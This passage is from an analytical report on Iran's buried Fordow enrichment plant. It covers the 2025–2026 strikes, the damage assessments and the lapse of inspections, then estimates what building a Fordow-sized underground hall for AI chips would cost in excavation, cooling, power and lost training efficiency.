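Secrecy appears to have added little to the cost of construction. Parchin was just as secret as Fordow, and tunneling there went ahead quickly. The main effects of secrecy were delay and the diplomatic damage when the plant was exposed. Secrecy and politics together account for two or three of the lost years, which at 8% a year add 17 to 26% to the penalty, about as much as the whole difference in construction costs. The diplomatic damage was almost certainly greater than everything else combined. Iran could have avoided most of it by declaring the plant, although enriching uranium there would still have violated the Security Council's orders to stop.

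Iran's main loss from keeping Fordow small was enrichment capacity, and tunnelling costs do not explain why it built so little there. Matching the plan for Natanz would have taken seventeen Fordows, whose shells and services would have cost about $460 million at the middle price. The centrifuges to fill them would have cost $1 billion, so if Iran could afford the centrifuges, it could also have afforded the underground space.

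The plant's purpose and the need for secrecy better explain its small size. The first planners wanted only enough material for a bomb or two a year, and they could not have secretly taken tens of thousands of centrifuges, or the uranium to feed them, from a programme under inspection.

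## 2025 and 2026: what the rock protected and what it did not

Burying Fordow could justify its cost either by keeping the centrifuges running through an attack or by deterring one. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* reports that on the first day Israel destroyed the above-ground pilot plant at Natanz and the site's electrical supply. Israel had no bomb that could reach the halls at Fordow, and nobody attacked them until the United States joined the war on 22 June.

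### The GBU-57 and the strike of 22 June

The American weapon was the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, the largest conventional bunker buster in the US arsenal. It weighs 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes), about a sixth of which is explosive. Most of the rest is a steel case, strong enough to hold together while the bomb's weight and speed drive it into the ground. A delayed fuse then sets it off below the surface. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) gives its reported penetration depth as 60 metres. Only the B-2 stealth bomber can carry it in combat.

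Fordow's halls reportedly lie at least 80 metres down, so a single bomb that penetrates 60 metres would stop at least 20 metres short. An attacker can reach deeper by dropping a second bomb into the hole left by the first, which CSIS calls "double tapping". The 60-metre figure is only a rough guide because, as Lerner (2026) points out in *Why Last Year's Bunker-Buster Success May Not Be Repeated At Pickaxe*, nobody has published how the bomb performs in different kinds of rock.

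American planners found an easier way in, through two ventilation shafts leading down towards the halls. Iran saw the danger and covered the shafts with concrete. Lerner cites General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the first bomb knocked off the concrete cap, and the next ones went down the open shaft at more than 1,000 feet (300 metres) per second and exploded in the plant's "mission space". This is the attacker's account, and no outsider has been able to check it.

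Seven B-2s attacked on 22 June, between 2:10 and 2:35 a.m. local time. They dropped twelve bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, while a submarine fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan. Later images of Fordow show six holes in two groups of three. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* interpreted this as two bombs per hole. That does not quite match several bombs following each other down one shaft, but a photograph cannot show how many bombs went through a hole.

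Albright and Faragasso worked out the aim points by laying the archive's tunnel drawings over satellite images. One group of holes is at a ventilation shaft that connects to the corridor between the plant's two main halls. The other is across the ridge, directly above the south end of the centrifuge hall. Workers had put up a service structure there in late 2009 and soon covered it with earth, but a satellite photographed it first, and the image was still usable sixteen years later.

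The hall's shape probably made the blast more damaging. Albright and Faragasso think the planners wanted a blast at the south end to travel the full length of the hall between its long side walls. The blast traps in the access tunnels would have been little use against an explosion that did not come from the entrances.

### The damage assessments

President Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. Within days the press obtained an early report in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months. According to CSIS, the agency wrote the report with "low confidence". In July the Pentagon put the delay at around two years.

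Outside analysts concentrated on the sites themselves. The fullest later review, *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, also quotes the IAEA's judgement from September 2025.

| Assessment | Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, June 2025 | Sites damaged but not destroyed, programme delayed by a few months | Early intelligence, "low confidence" |
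| Albright and Faragasso, June 2025 | Fordow "likely severely damaged or destroyed" | Position of the holes, compared with archive drawings and images from 2009 |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | Programme delayed by around two years | Not public |
| CSIS, summer 2025 | Significant damage and no enrichment, but programme not eliminated | Images of craters, earthmoving and new roads |
| IAEA, September 2025 | Fordow "expected to have suffered very significant damage" | Satellite images, no access |
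| Albright and colleagues, November 2025 | Damage "likely significant", site dormant | Images up to 2 November |

The two American estimates, which seem contradictory, are both of the delay to Iran's whole programme. That delay depends on how much enriched uranium and how many spare centrifuges Iran had elsewhere, so an analyst could believe that every centrifuge at Fordow was destroyed and still expect a short delay. None of the outside groups thought the plant could still enrich uranium.

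Iran's account moved in the same direction. Iran first called the damage "quite superficial", but its foreign minister later acknowledged that it was severe. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that by November 2025 Iranian officials had said the country was no longer enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. Governments seldom volunteer that an enemy's attack worked, so the admission is fairly good evidence. But Iran also had another reason to say it had stopped enriching, since that gives its enemies less cause to bomb it again.

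### What satellites can establish

Satellite images show that a plant has stopped much more clearly than they show what is left of it. In late July 2025 Iran built roads to the holes at Fordow and set up a crane beside one shaft, probably to inspect the damage. It then removed the crane and filled the holes with soil. On 2 November the tunnel entrances were also still full of soil. A plant with no ventilation and no open entrance is not enriching uranium. The evidence at Natanz was less direct. Iran had scattered at least 19 chillers around the grounds, apparently to protect them from another attack, and a working plant would have needed them for cooling.

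None of this establishes whether the centrifuges were wrecked or Iran could repair them. Wreckage seems much more likely, because centrifuges are so fragile. In Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026), Jarrett Ley of The Washington Post explained that a bomb exploding in the rock above a hall could shake the machines badly enough to disable them without breaking through. Cutting the electricity can also wreck them, since a rotor that slows down uncontrolled may tear itself apart. Fordow's centrifuges could therefore have been lost even if Caine's account of the shafts is wrong.

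On 13 June, Albright's institute reported that Israel had destroyed the pilot plant and the power supply at Natanz. Images from the next day showed two or three small craters above the underground halls, consistent with a narrow penetrating bomb, so the institute raised its estimate of the damage to the halls. Even Israeli officials were unsure how well those bombs had worked.

A clear image can also support opposite conclusions. Before the American strike, a satellite photographed a line of trucks outside one of Fordow's tunnel entrances. Many people assumed Iran was taking out uranium or centrifuges. Albright and Faragasso suggest Iran may have been bringing valuables in, because it believed the mountain was the safest place for them.

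### The 2026 campaign and the uranium at Fordow

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In its report to the board that June, the IAEA listed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, and to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, but no new damage at Fordow. An analysis by Albright's institute, reported by The Jerusalem Post (2026), found little new damage to the enrichment sites. The attackers had concentrated on places where Iran might turn enriched uranium into a weapon.

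Fighting resumed in the summer, and Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported strikes near Fordow that mainly hit air defences and a research centre, not the plant. The plant's four tunnel entrances were still under debris in mid-May, and images released in June showed new obstacles on the roads leading to them. The attackers' restraint suggests that they did not think the plant was working, though the halls may not have been empty.

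As much as 80 kg of uranium enriched to 60% may still be inside Fordow. Ynet reports this unconfirmed estimate by Albright's institute alongside an estimate of 265 to 287 kg at Isfahan and the remainder at Natanz. The three amounts add up to the 440.9 kg that the IAEA believes Iran had on 13 June 2025. Eighty kilograms is about two and a half months of Fordow's production at its last known rate. It contains 48 kg of uranium-235, or slightly less than two significant quantities.

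Uranium hexafluoride survives an attack far better than centrifuges do. Iran keeps its 60% enriched uranium in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. They need no electricity or ventilation, and people could move them without heavy equipment. If some are at Fordow, the rock and soil now protect them from further bombing but also keep Iran from reaching them. Digging them out would take earthmoving that satellites could see.

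The IAEA has been unable to inspect the bombed sites. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, agreed in Cairo that September on a procedure for resuming inspections, and declared the agreement over on 20 November, after the agency's board passed a resolution on Iran. In February 2026 Iran wrote that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) shows Iran still making the same argument in September. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station in June, but as of 13 November 2026 they had not returned to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters.

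Iran's fear of inspections is understandable, because inspectors would establish which machines and materials had survived, and an enemy could use their findings to choose new targets. But while Iran refuses inspections, nobody can verify its claim to have stopped enriching uranium.

### The Isfahan plant

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day but cancelled when the bombing began. By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it contained nuclear material, or what condition it was in.

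The leading guess is that the plant is in a tunnel complex in a mountain beside Isfahan's main nuclear site. Diplomats told Reuters they believed this, and Albright's institute had reached the same conclusion. The IAEA offered to begin with the design papers, either at the site or at the AEOI's offices in Tehran. Meeting in Tehran would not have required Iran to take inspectors into a tunnel. In February 2026 Iran replied only that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", without giving its location.

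At Isfahan, the United States struck the tunnel entrances with cruise missiles, not the GBU-57s it dropped on Fordow, and appears to have collapsed them. Albright and colleagues judged that Iran had probably regained access to the northern entrance before the end of June 2025, days after the strike. By November it had put up two thick barriers in front, apparently to stop a missile from flying straight in. Delrue (2026), in *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*, reports that Iran had buried all three entrances by the following February, shortly before the second campaign.

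Closing a tunnel from outside gains an attacker little time unless they are willing to keep striking it. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranian personnel can still reach the uranium at Isfahan through a narrow opening.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran has done much more building at Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, which outsiders call Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometres south of Natanz. Iran announced this site for assembling centrifuges after the 2020 sabotage at Natanz. Neither Israel nor the United States visibly attacked it in June 2025.

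CSIS tracked the work with satellite radar, which detects hard surfaces and disturbed ground through cloud and at night. Heavy construction lasted from 2020 to April 2024, followed by a quieter period. From January 2026 the radar recorded more activity on the site's roads than at any time since work began. Photographs from July and August show new concrete on the roads, stronger tunnel entrances, and shrinking heaps of excavated rock. CSIS concluded that Iran was probably moving from digging to fitting out the inside. The work continued after 17 June, when Iran signed a memorandum with the United States promising to keep its nuclear programme at the "status quo".

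The site may be deeper than Fordow, but nobody outside Iran can be sure. Lerner gives a range of 80 to 145 metres of rock overhead, based on the height of the mountain above the entrances. CSIS mentions estimates of 80 to 100 metres but has little confidence in them, because they rely on the volume of excavated rock, which is the same whether a tunnel slopes downwards or runs level.

Depth may also matter less than the route of the ventilation passages. Lerner notes that powered fans can push air through bent or sideways passages, so Pickaxe Mountain need not have a straight shaft like Fordow's. The tunnel entrances already have a U-shaped bend that would weaken a blast. If Iran has built similar bends into the ventilation, a GBU-57 would have to penetrate the full thickness of the rock. CSIS thinks the United States might choose to collapse the entrances instead, as it did at Isfahan.

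In July 2026 Trump said American forces would hit the area "pretty soon", but by August they had not. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*, explains that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity, fresh stocks of the bombs, and planning accurate to within metres. Western intelligence had reportedly tracked centrifuges going into the mountain since the autumn of 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor rule this out, but it doubted that Iran was enriching there yet, because the place still looked like a building site, with construction vehicles and no extra security.

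In September 2025 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite images could not show what was happening at the mountain and that inspectors should go and see. He was right about the images, but his government has not let the inspectors in.

Press TV's *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) claimed in November that Pickaxe Mountain's depth and geology put the site beyond the reach of available weapons. Two months earlier, Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reported that a Pentagon agency was hurrying to test munitions that might go deeper than the GBU-57. Iran cannot add rock above halls it has already dug, so any protection from depth alone may shrink as bombs improve.

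### Whether burying Fordow paid

The June 2025 war came close to a controlled comparison, because within twelve days the same two countries attacked sites with different amounts of cover.

| Site | Cover | Attack in June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz pilot plant | None | Israeli strikes on the first day | Destroyed |
| Natanz main plant | Concrete and earth | Loss of power, small Israeli penetrating bombs, two GBU-57s | Out of operation, probably destroyed |
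| Fordow | At least 80 m of rock, reportedly | Twelve GBU-57s | Out of operation, damage inside unverified |
| Isfahan tunnels | A mountain | Cruise missiles at the entrances | One entrance probably usable again within days |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Perhaps 80 to 145 m of rock | None visible | Construction continued |

Burying Fordow can be seen as a failure, because Iran lost both that plant and its shallower one at Natanz in the same war. After 24 June, it had no enrichment plant that outsiders knew to be working. Fordow had also enriched uranium for only nine or ten years before the attacks, excluding the pause under the 2015 agreement, compared with about 18 years at Natanz.

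The failure also had a cause that more rock would not have fixed. A working plant needs openings for air, power and access, and an attacker can aim at any of them. Pickaxe Mountain needs these openings too, though they may be better designed.

One argument that burying Fordow was worth the money is that it made the plant harder to attack. The United States used one GBU-57 for roughly every 600 SWU per year of working capacity at Fordow, and one for every 16,700 at Natanz. The ratio of about 27 to 1 overstates the difference in effort required, since Israel had already damaged Natanz and a cautious planner may have sent more bombs to Fordow than the job needed. Still, burial had added only about a fifth to the cost of an installed centrifuge, and it forced the United States to use up scarce bombs. Ben-Yishai now gives the shortage of these bombs as one reason for the delay in striking Pickaxe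 Mountain.

Israel could wreck Natanz without help, but Fordow's depth meant that it needed an American president's consent to destroy that plant, and none gave it until 2025. This plausibly protected the other plants too, because bombing Natanz while Fordow survived would have achieved little and might have pushed Iran to build a weapon. The effect is hard to test, because Israel also had to consider Iranian retaliation and American opposition. It left the unprotected pilot plant alone for just as long, and it eventually attacked without a weapon that could destroy Fordow and without waiting for American bombers.

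Burying Fordow gave Iran nine days between the first Israeli strikes and the American one. The pre-war estimate was that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for its first bomb in two or three days, so if the plant could still run, Iran had time to make enough for more than one. There is no public evidence that it tried. Even with the uranium, Iran could not easily have built a weapon, because Israel was bombing the facilities and killing the scientists it would have needed.

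Being buried probably made Fordow more valuable in negotiations, since Iran kept the plant in 2015. A plant that Israel could have destroyed on its own would have been easier to bargain away. But part of Fordow's value came from what it could produce rather than from the rock, and Iran also bargained over Natanz.

On balance, burying the plant was worth the money. By the middle estimates, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuge places cost about $14 million more than the same number at Natanz. Iran had spent far more than that on the programme, so even a small chance of delaying an attack or winning better terms would justify the extra expense. The years of secrecy are harder to defend, because being found out damaged Iran diplomatically.

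## What it would cost to put AI chips underground

If a centrifuge cost $20,000, building inside the mountain added about a fifth to the cost of each centrifuge position at Fordow. AI chips cost far more than centrifuges per square metre of floor, so excavation should add a smaller share to their cost. They also draw far more electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the operator has to remove from the mountain.

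### What an AI data centre spends its money on

An AI data centre is a building full of racks, which are cabinets of processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), connected by fast cables. Builders measure a site's size by its electric power, so the usual measure of cost is dollars per megawatt.

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a typical site costs $44 million per megawatt of server power. IT hardware accounts for $30 million of that, and the other $14 million pays for electrical and cooling equipment, the building, labour and land.

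A more recent estimate gives hardware almost the same share of the cost. In June 2026 the chairman of Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, said a one-gigawatt site using NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion. It would hold about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, according to Mujtaba in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The racks would therefore cost $32 billion, or 69% of the total, compared with 68% for IT hardware in Epoch AI's estimate. The rack price is uncertain, and the bank Morgan Stanley put it at about $7.8 million, according to Zafar in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

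Foxconn's one-gigawatt figure seems to include power for the whole site, while Epoch AI's includes only the servers. A Vera Rubin rack draws about 230 kilowatts at full power, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*, so Foxconn's 3,557 racks would use only 0.82 gigawatts. The rest presumably goes to cooling, networking and losses. Dividing Foxconn's totals by the number of racks avoids this mismatch and gives $13.2 million and 281 kilowatts per rack, with everything included.

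Power equipment costs more than cooling equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that the investment firm Bernstein estimated the cost of a gigawatt at about $35 billion in late 2025. Mechanical and electrical systems make up nearly a third of that. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers for 5%, uninterruptible power supplies, which bridge short power cuts, for 4%, and cooling for another 4%.

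If two thirds of the budget goes to IT hardware and nearly all the rest to mechanical and electrical systems, only a few per cent is left for walls, a roof and land. Tunnelling replaces only this last part of the cost.

### A Fordow-sized hall full of AI racks

The estimate below is original to this report. It combines published figures to estimate the cost of a hall that nobody has designed, starting with the dimensions of Fordow's main hall, 250 by 13 metres.

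The floor space per rack comes from NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*. Its example site has 1,536 GPU racks in a building of 972,500 square feet (90,300 square metres), or 59 square metres per rack. The rack itself takes up only a small part of that, because the figure covers the whole building, including corridors, network rooms and space for cooling equipment.

| Quantity | Basis | Result |
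|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 250 m × 13 m | 3,250 m² |
| Racks | 59 m² each | 55 |
| GPUs | 72 per rack | 3,960 |
| Power at the racks | 230 kW each | 12.7 MW |
| Power for the whole site | 281 kW per rack | 15.5 MW |
| Cost of the racks | $9.1 million each | $500 million |
| Cost of an ordinary site with the same racks | $13.2 million per rack | $727 million |

At the middle prices used for Fordow, the rock shell costs $17.1 million, including access tunnels and side rooms. This adds 2.4% to the $727 million. At five times those prices, the shell costs $86 million, almost exactly the high estimate for Fordow, and adds 12%.

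The hall could hold fewer or more racks than the table shows. NVIDIA's example site provides only 156 kilowatts per rack, including cooling, which is less than a Vera Rubin rack draws at full power. If the limit is how much power and cooling fits on each square metre, the hall would hold 37 racks. But Fordow's plan has side rooms that could hold much of the supporting equipment. If that halved the space each rack needs in the main hall, 110 would fit.

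| Rock price | Shell | Added cost, 37 racks | Added cost, 55 racks | Added cost, 110 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Fordow estimate | $5.6 million | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Middle Fordow estimate | $17.1 million | 3.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Five times the middle estimate | $86 million | 17% | 12% | 6% |

All these percentages are slightly too high, because the cost of the ordinary site already includes a building that the tunnel would replace.

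The same shell added more than a quarter to the price of Fordow's centrifuges, because they cost much less than the AI racks that would fit in the same space. Three thousand IR-1s at $20,000 each come to $60 million, while 55 racks cost $500 million, more than eight times as much.

The hall would provide about 35,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. This assumes that a Vera Rubin chip does 8-bit arithmetic at half its published 4-bit training rate. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the power needed for 100,000 H100s, with their servers and network, at about 150 megawatts, so 35,000 of them would need over 50 megawatts. Better chips increase the computing capacity of a hall, as the IR-6 centrifuge increased Fordow's enrichment capacity.

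### Getting the heat out

Fordow's main hall probably drew about half a megawatt. An AI hall of the same size would have to get rid of 12.7 megawatts of heat, about 25 times as much. Air alone could not practically remove that much heat. If the air warmed by 10°C, the hall would need about 1,050 cubic metres of it a second, which would create a wind of over 100 kilometres an hour in a tunnel six metres high and six wide.

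Water cooling makes the heat manageable. NVIDIA specifies at least 1.5 litres of coolant a minute for each kilowatt, or about 320 litres a second for the whole hall. A pipe 45 centimetres across can carry that at two metres a second, with another pipe for the return. Vera Rubin racks can use water as warm as 45°C, so in most climates the operator can cool it with outside air instead of the refrigeration machines that older sites need.

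In NVIDIA's design, the chips' heat goes to dry coolers, which are large banks of finned tubes and fans that stand outdoors at both ends of the site. They need so much moving air that they are very hard to bury. An attacker who destroys them stops the chips within minutes unless the operator has somewhere else to put the heat.

A tank of cold water inside the mountain could absorb the chips' heat for a while. If the water warmed from 15°C to 45°C, each day of full operation would require about 8,700 cubic metres. Excavating that much space costs $2.6 million at Fordow's middle price, so a tank could cover a repair of a few days cheaply. Lasting through a long war would be expensive, because the space for a month's water would cost $78 million, more than four times the cost of the hall's shell.

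A site beside cold, deep water could leave much less cooling equipment exposed. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former mine on Norway's west coast, pumps in fjord water at 8°C. Its third level has twelve heat exchangers of 7.5 megawatts each, according to BeBeez. The exchangers are inside the mountain, and two of them could cool the hypothetical hall, so only the intake and outlet would be exposed. However, few mountains are next to a fjord.

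### Power, backup and what stays on the surface

Supplying power takes much less space than removing heat, because a few cables can carry 15 megawatts through a tunnel. The weak points are the transmission line and the substation, where transformers reduce the voltage. NVIDIA's example puts the substation outdoors. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* reports that when Lefdal raised its grid connection from 20 to 80 megawatts, it built the new transformers in separate halls deep in the mountain to keep out people and drones.

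Ordinary AI sites are not designed to keep computing through a long power cut. In NVIDIA's design, standby generators support the core network and its cooling, while the GPUs, which are most of the load, can stop. This makes sense for a commercial operator, since generators for every GPU would be expensive and seldom run. But a hardened site built this way would stop computing when the grid failed, even if its chips were undamaged.

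Keeping the chips running would take a small diesel power station. At about four kilowatt-hours per litre, generating 15.5 megawatts would use about 93,000 litres of fuel a day. Excavating space in the rock for a month's fuel would cost under $1 million. The engines are a bigger problem because, at 40% efficiency, they would produce about 23 megawatts of waste heat, more than the racks do. They would also need air, an exhaust and openings to the surface, and bombs reached Fordow through similar openings.

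At Bernstein's prices, generators, transformers, uninterruptible power supplies and cooling together cost about $6.7 million per megawatt, or $103 million for the hall. If protecting or duplicating all four doubled their cost, the site would cost 14% more, an increase about six times what the rock adds at the middle price. Some of that protection is cheap compared with the losses it could prevent. A complete spare set of transformers would cost about $27 million, while idle racks lose $10 million of value a month.

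On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby damaged one in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, and expected a prolonged recovery. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a company that rents out computing from very large sites. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in AWS's Emirati region went offline. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the outages affected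 banking and payments.

A tunnel would probably have protected the servers from these drones, which are far less powerful than the bombs used on Fordow. A thick concrete roof might also have protected them, at lower cost, but neither would have protected a substation outside.

### Data centres already inside mountains

The Lefdal mine data centre is the best real test of how much building in rock adds to the cost, and it suggests a saving. The company says that reusing the mine costs 40 to 50% as much as building above ground, according to Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*. This is a seller's figure, and it must cover only the building, since servers cost the same in either place. But it is plausible, because miners had already paid for the excavation. A builder who finds a suitable old mine might pay nothing extra to build underground.

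Lefdal has had more trouble filling its space than creating it, and like Fordow before 2024, the mine had far more room than its owner could use. It has 120,000 square metres of underground space, equal to 37 of Fordow's main halls, according to Business Norway's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter*. Computer Weekly reported that in 2020 the mine had room for 200 megawatts of computing but only 10 in operation. Even after the later expansion, the grid connection could supply only 80 megawatts.

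Being underground does not seem to increase Lefdal's electricity use. The site's total power use is 1.15 times what its computers draw, at least with low-power racks. That is close to the 1.14 that Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* assumes for AI sites in general.

China's largest example, a data centre that the internet company Tencent built in Guizhou province, is mostly above ground. It has tunnels inside a hill 100 metres high, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter*. The tunnels cover a little over 30,000 of the site's roughly 470,000 square metres. The complex can hold 300,000 servers, and China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that one sixth of them are underground. Tencent had the hill, the tunnellers and a reason to want protection, but still planned to put 250,000 servers on the surface. Cost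 may not have been the reason, but the choice suggests that tunnels were not the cheapest or easiest place for most of the servers.

Hong Kong's government has studied caverns more systematically because it is short of land. The engineering firm Arup did the work for the government's Civil Engineering and Development Department. The department's *Hong Kong Underground Space Study Executive Summary* gives an upper range of HK$1,500 to 2,000 per cubic metre for excavation and temporary support, in roughly 2011 prices, and HK$2,500 to 3,500 with a concrete lining. The lined price is $320 to $450 per cubic metre, compared with $300 in the middle case for Fordow. At that price, the AI hall's shell would cost $18 million to $26 million, or 2.5 to 3.5% of the cost of the site. These figures exclude preliminaries, such as setting up the works, and construction prices have risen since. If the price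 were doubled, the shell would cost 5 to 7% as much as the site.

Arup named data centres as a suitable use for caverns because rock reduces the risk from accidents, blasts and terrorism. The Register covered the idea in *Hong Kong plans cavernous underground data centres* (2013). But two of Arup's arguments for caverns do not apply well to AI. Arup argued that caverns free valuable surface land, but an AI site can go wherever land is cheap and power is available. It also argued that the surrounding rock insulates a cavern and cuts the energy needed for heating and cooling by 50 to 80%, but insulation does not help a hall that has to lose 12.7 megawatts of heat all year round.

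The study also found that underground facilities generally cost more to run. In 2025, CEDD still said that cavern projects had higher initial costs and took longer than surface projects.

Engineers in Singapore gave a less favourable estimate, putting underground construction at about four times the cost of surface projects, according to Wild Singapore News' *JTC looking at plan for underground science city* (2012). If the building shell is 5% of an AI site's cost, which is consistent with the breakdowns above, quadrupling the shell's cost adds 15% to the total. Applying the same multiple to everything except the IT hardware would nearly double the cost of the site, but equipment such as transformers does not cost four times as much because it is installed in a tunnel. Singapore's industrial developer, JTC, later agreed with a data-centre company in the Keppel group to study underground sites,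 according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific.

### The cost of being small

Small AI sites, like small centrifuge plants, spread their fixed costs over fewer machines, but modular equipment reduces this disadvantage. The manufacturer Supermicro sells Vera Rubin systems in five-megawatt units of 1,152 GPUs and combines them into sites of up to a gigawatt, according to its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. The hypothetical hall would hold a little over three of these units.

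The available figures don't isolate how much more a smaller site costs per megawatt. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year. In an earlier version, a 100-megawatt site cost $10.8 million per megawatt, or 27% more. But that version was also based on older servers and different input prices, so size explains only part of the gap.

At least one small site appears to have cost no more per megawatt than usual. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* describes a surface data centre with 42 megawatts of IT power, about 51,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $1.6 billion. That is $38 million per megawatt, less than the $44 million Epoch AI considers typical. The chips are an older model, and the cost is an estimate based partly on satellite images. Still, if small sites were much more expensive per megawatt, this one should show some sign of it. The hall would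 have only about a third as much power, so some extra cost per megawatt seems likely.

The halls' small size is a much greater problem for training a leading AI model than for running one. In 2025 Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Matching that would take about 40 of these halls. Excavating them would cost about $700 million, still 2.4% of the $29 billion total. If the halls were all in one mountain, they might work as a single machine, although NVIDIA's design limits the cables between racks to 500 metres.

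Halls in different mountains could also share a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that advances in distributed training could let sites of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. The hall, with 3,960 chips, is close to that size.

A training run split across distant sites would waste some of the chips' computing. The chips process different batches of data and repeatedly combine their results to update one model. Links between distant sites are slower, so the chips either wait for each other or combine their results less often. If they combine results less often, each site's copy of the model drifts away from the rest, and the run may need more computing to reach the same quality.

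Losing a share e of the work makes each useful unit cost 1/(1 − e) times as much. A 10% loss adds 11% to the cost, and a 30% loss adds 43%. A 2.3% loss would add as much as excavating all the rock at the middle price. For a builder who needs dozens of separate sites, the efficiency of the links therefore matters far more than the price of tunnelling.

Separate halls could each run many copies of a finished model without exchanging data. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) calculates that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about six Rubin chips to hold its weights, the numbers that training produces. Serving users takes more memory, but one rack has 72 chips. The builder would first need a larger site elsewhere to train the model, much as Fordow needed Natanz.

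### Tunnels that take years and chips that age

A unit of separative work will be as useful in ten years as it is today, and Fordow still had 1,044 first-generation centrifuges running in 2025. Chips lose value much faster than centrifuges. Teague and colleagues put the interval between GPU generations at 12 to 18 months. Ibarra and colleagues compared early results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin with those for the previous generation, GB200, using software from July 2026. Rubin produced the same output for about two thirds of the cost at ordinary speeds and about a third at high speeds. The Rubin results came from pre-production hardware running a single older model, so the gap may change.

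A one-gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if its chips last three years and $7 billion if they last seven, according to Epoch AI's figures. That difference is larger than any the cost of excavation could plausibly make.

The builder can dig the tunnel first and buy the chips afterwards, so chip ageing is not in itself a good argument against a tunnel. Before buying the chips, the builder has tied up only the money spent on excavation and services. The tunnel also outlasts the chips. Epoch AI converts capital costs into yearly costs by multiplying them by 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings. At those rates, the racks cost $120 million a year and the shell costs $2.2 million.

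Having the chips ready before the tunnel is expensive. Every month that $500 million of racks stand idle costs $10 million, so 52 days of waiting cost as much as the entire shell. Iran left most of Fordow's centrifuges idle for years, but at a capital cost of only a few million dollars a year.

How long tunnelling delays the site therefore matters. Epoch AI found that large American data centres take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Excavation took less than a year at both Parchin and the Norwegian ice rink, so a builder with a good site could do much of the digging while waiting for a grid connection. Hong Kong's experience suggests some delay is normal even without the secrecy and politics that slowed Fordow.

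Delay also does more harm in a race. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continues, the record will more than triple while a builder waits a year for a tunnel. The builder can make up part of the difference by buying newer chips when the tunnel is finished, but has to do without the computing until then.

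Refitting an old hall is harder for chips than it was for centrifuges, where Iran could put IR-6s in the places of IR-1s. New AI racks tend to need more power, and NVIDIA's design allows for up to 330 kilowatts each. A 12.7-megawatt hall could run only 38 racks at that level, leaving almost a third of its places empty. The new racks would still do more work per megawatt, but to use the whole floor the operator would have to add cables, pipes and cooling. Louis Wong, a rock engineer quoted in the Singapore article, warned that power and water facilities are much less convenient to change below ground. Digging wider service tunnels at the start would cost little by comparison.

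### How small or large the penalty could be

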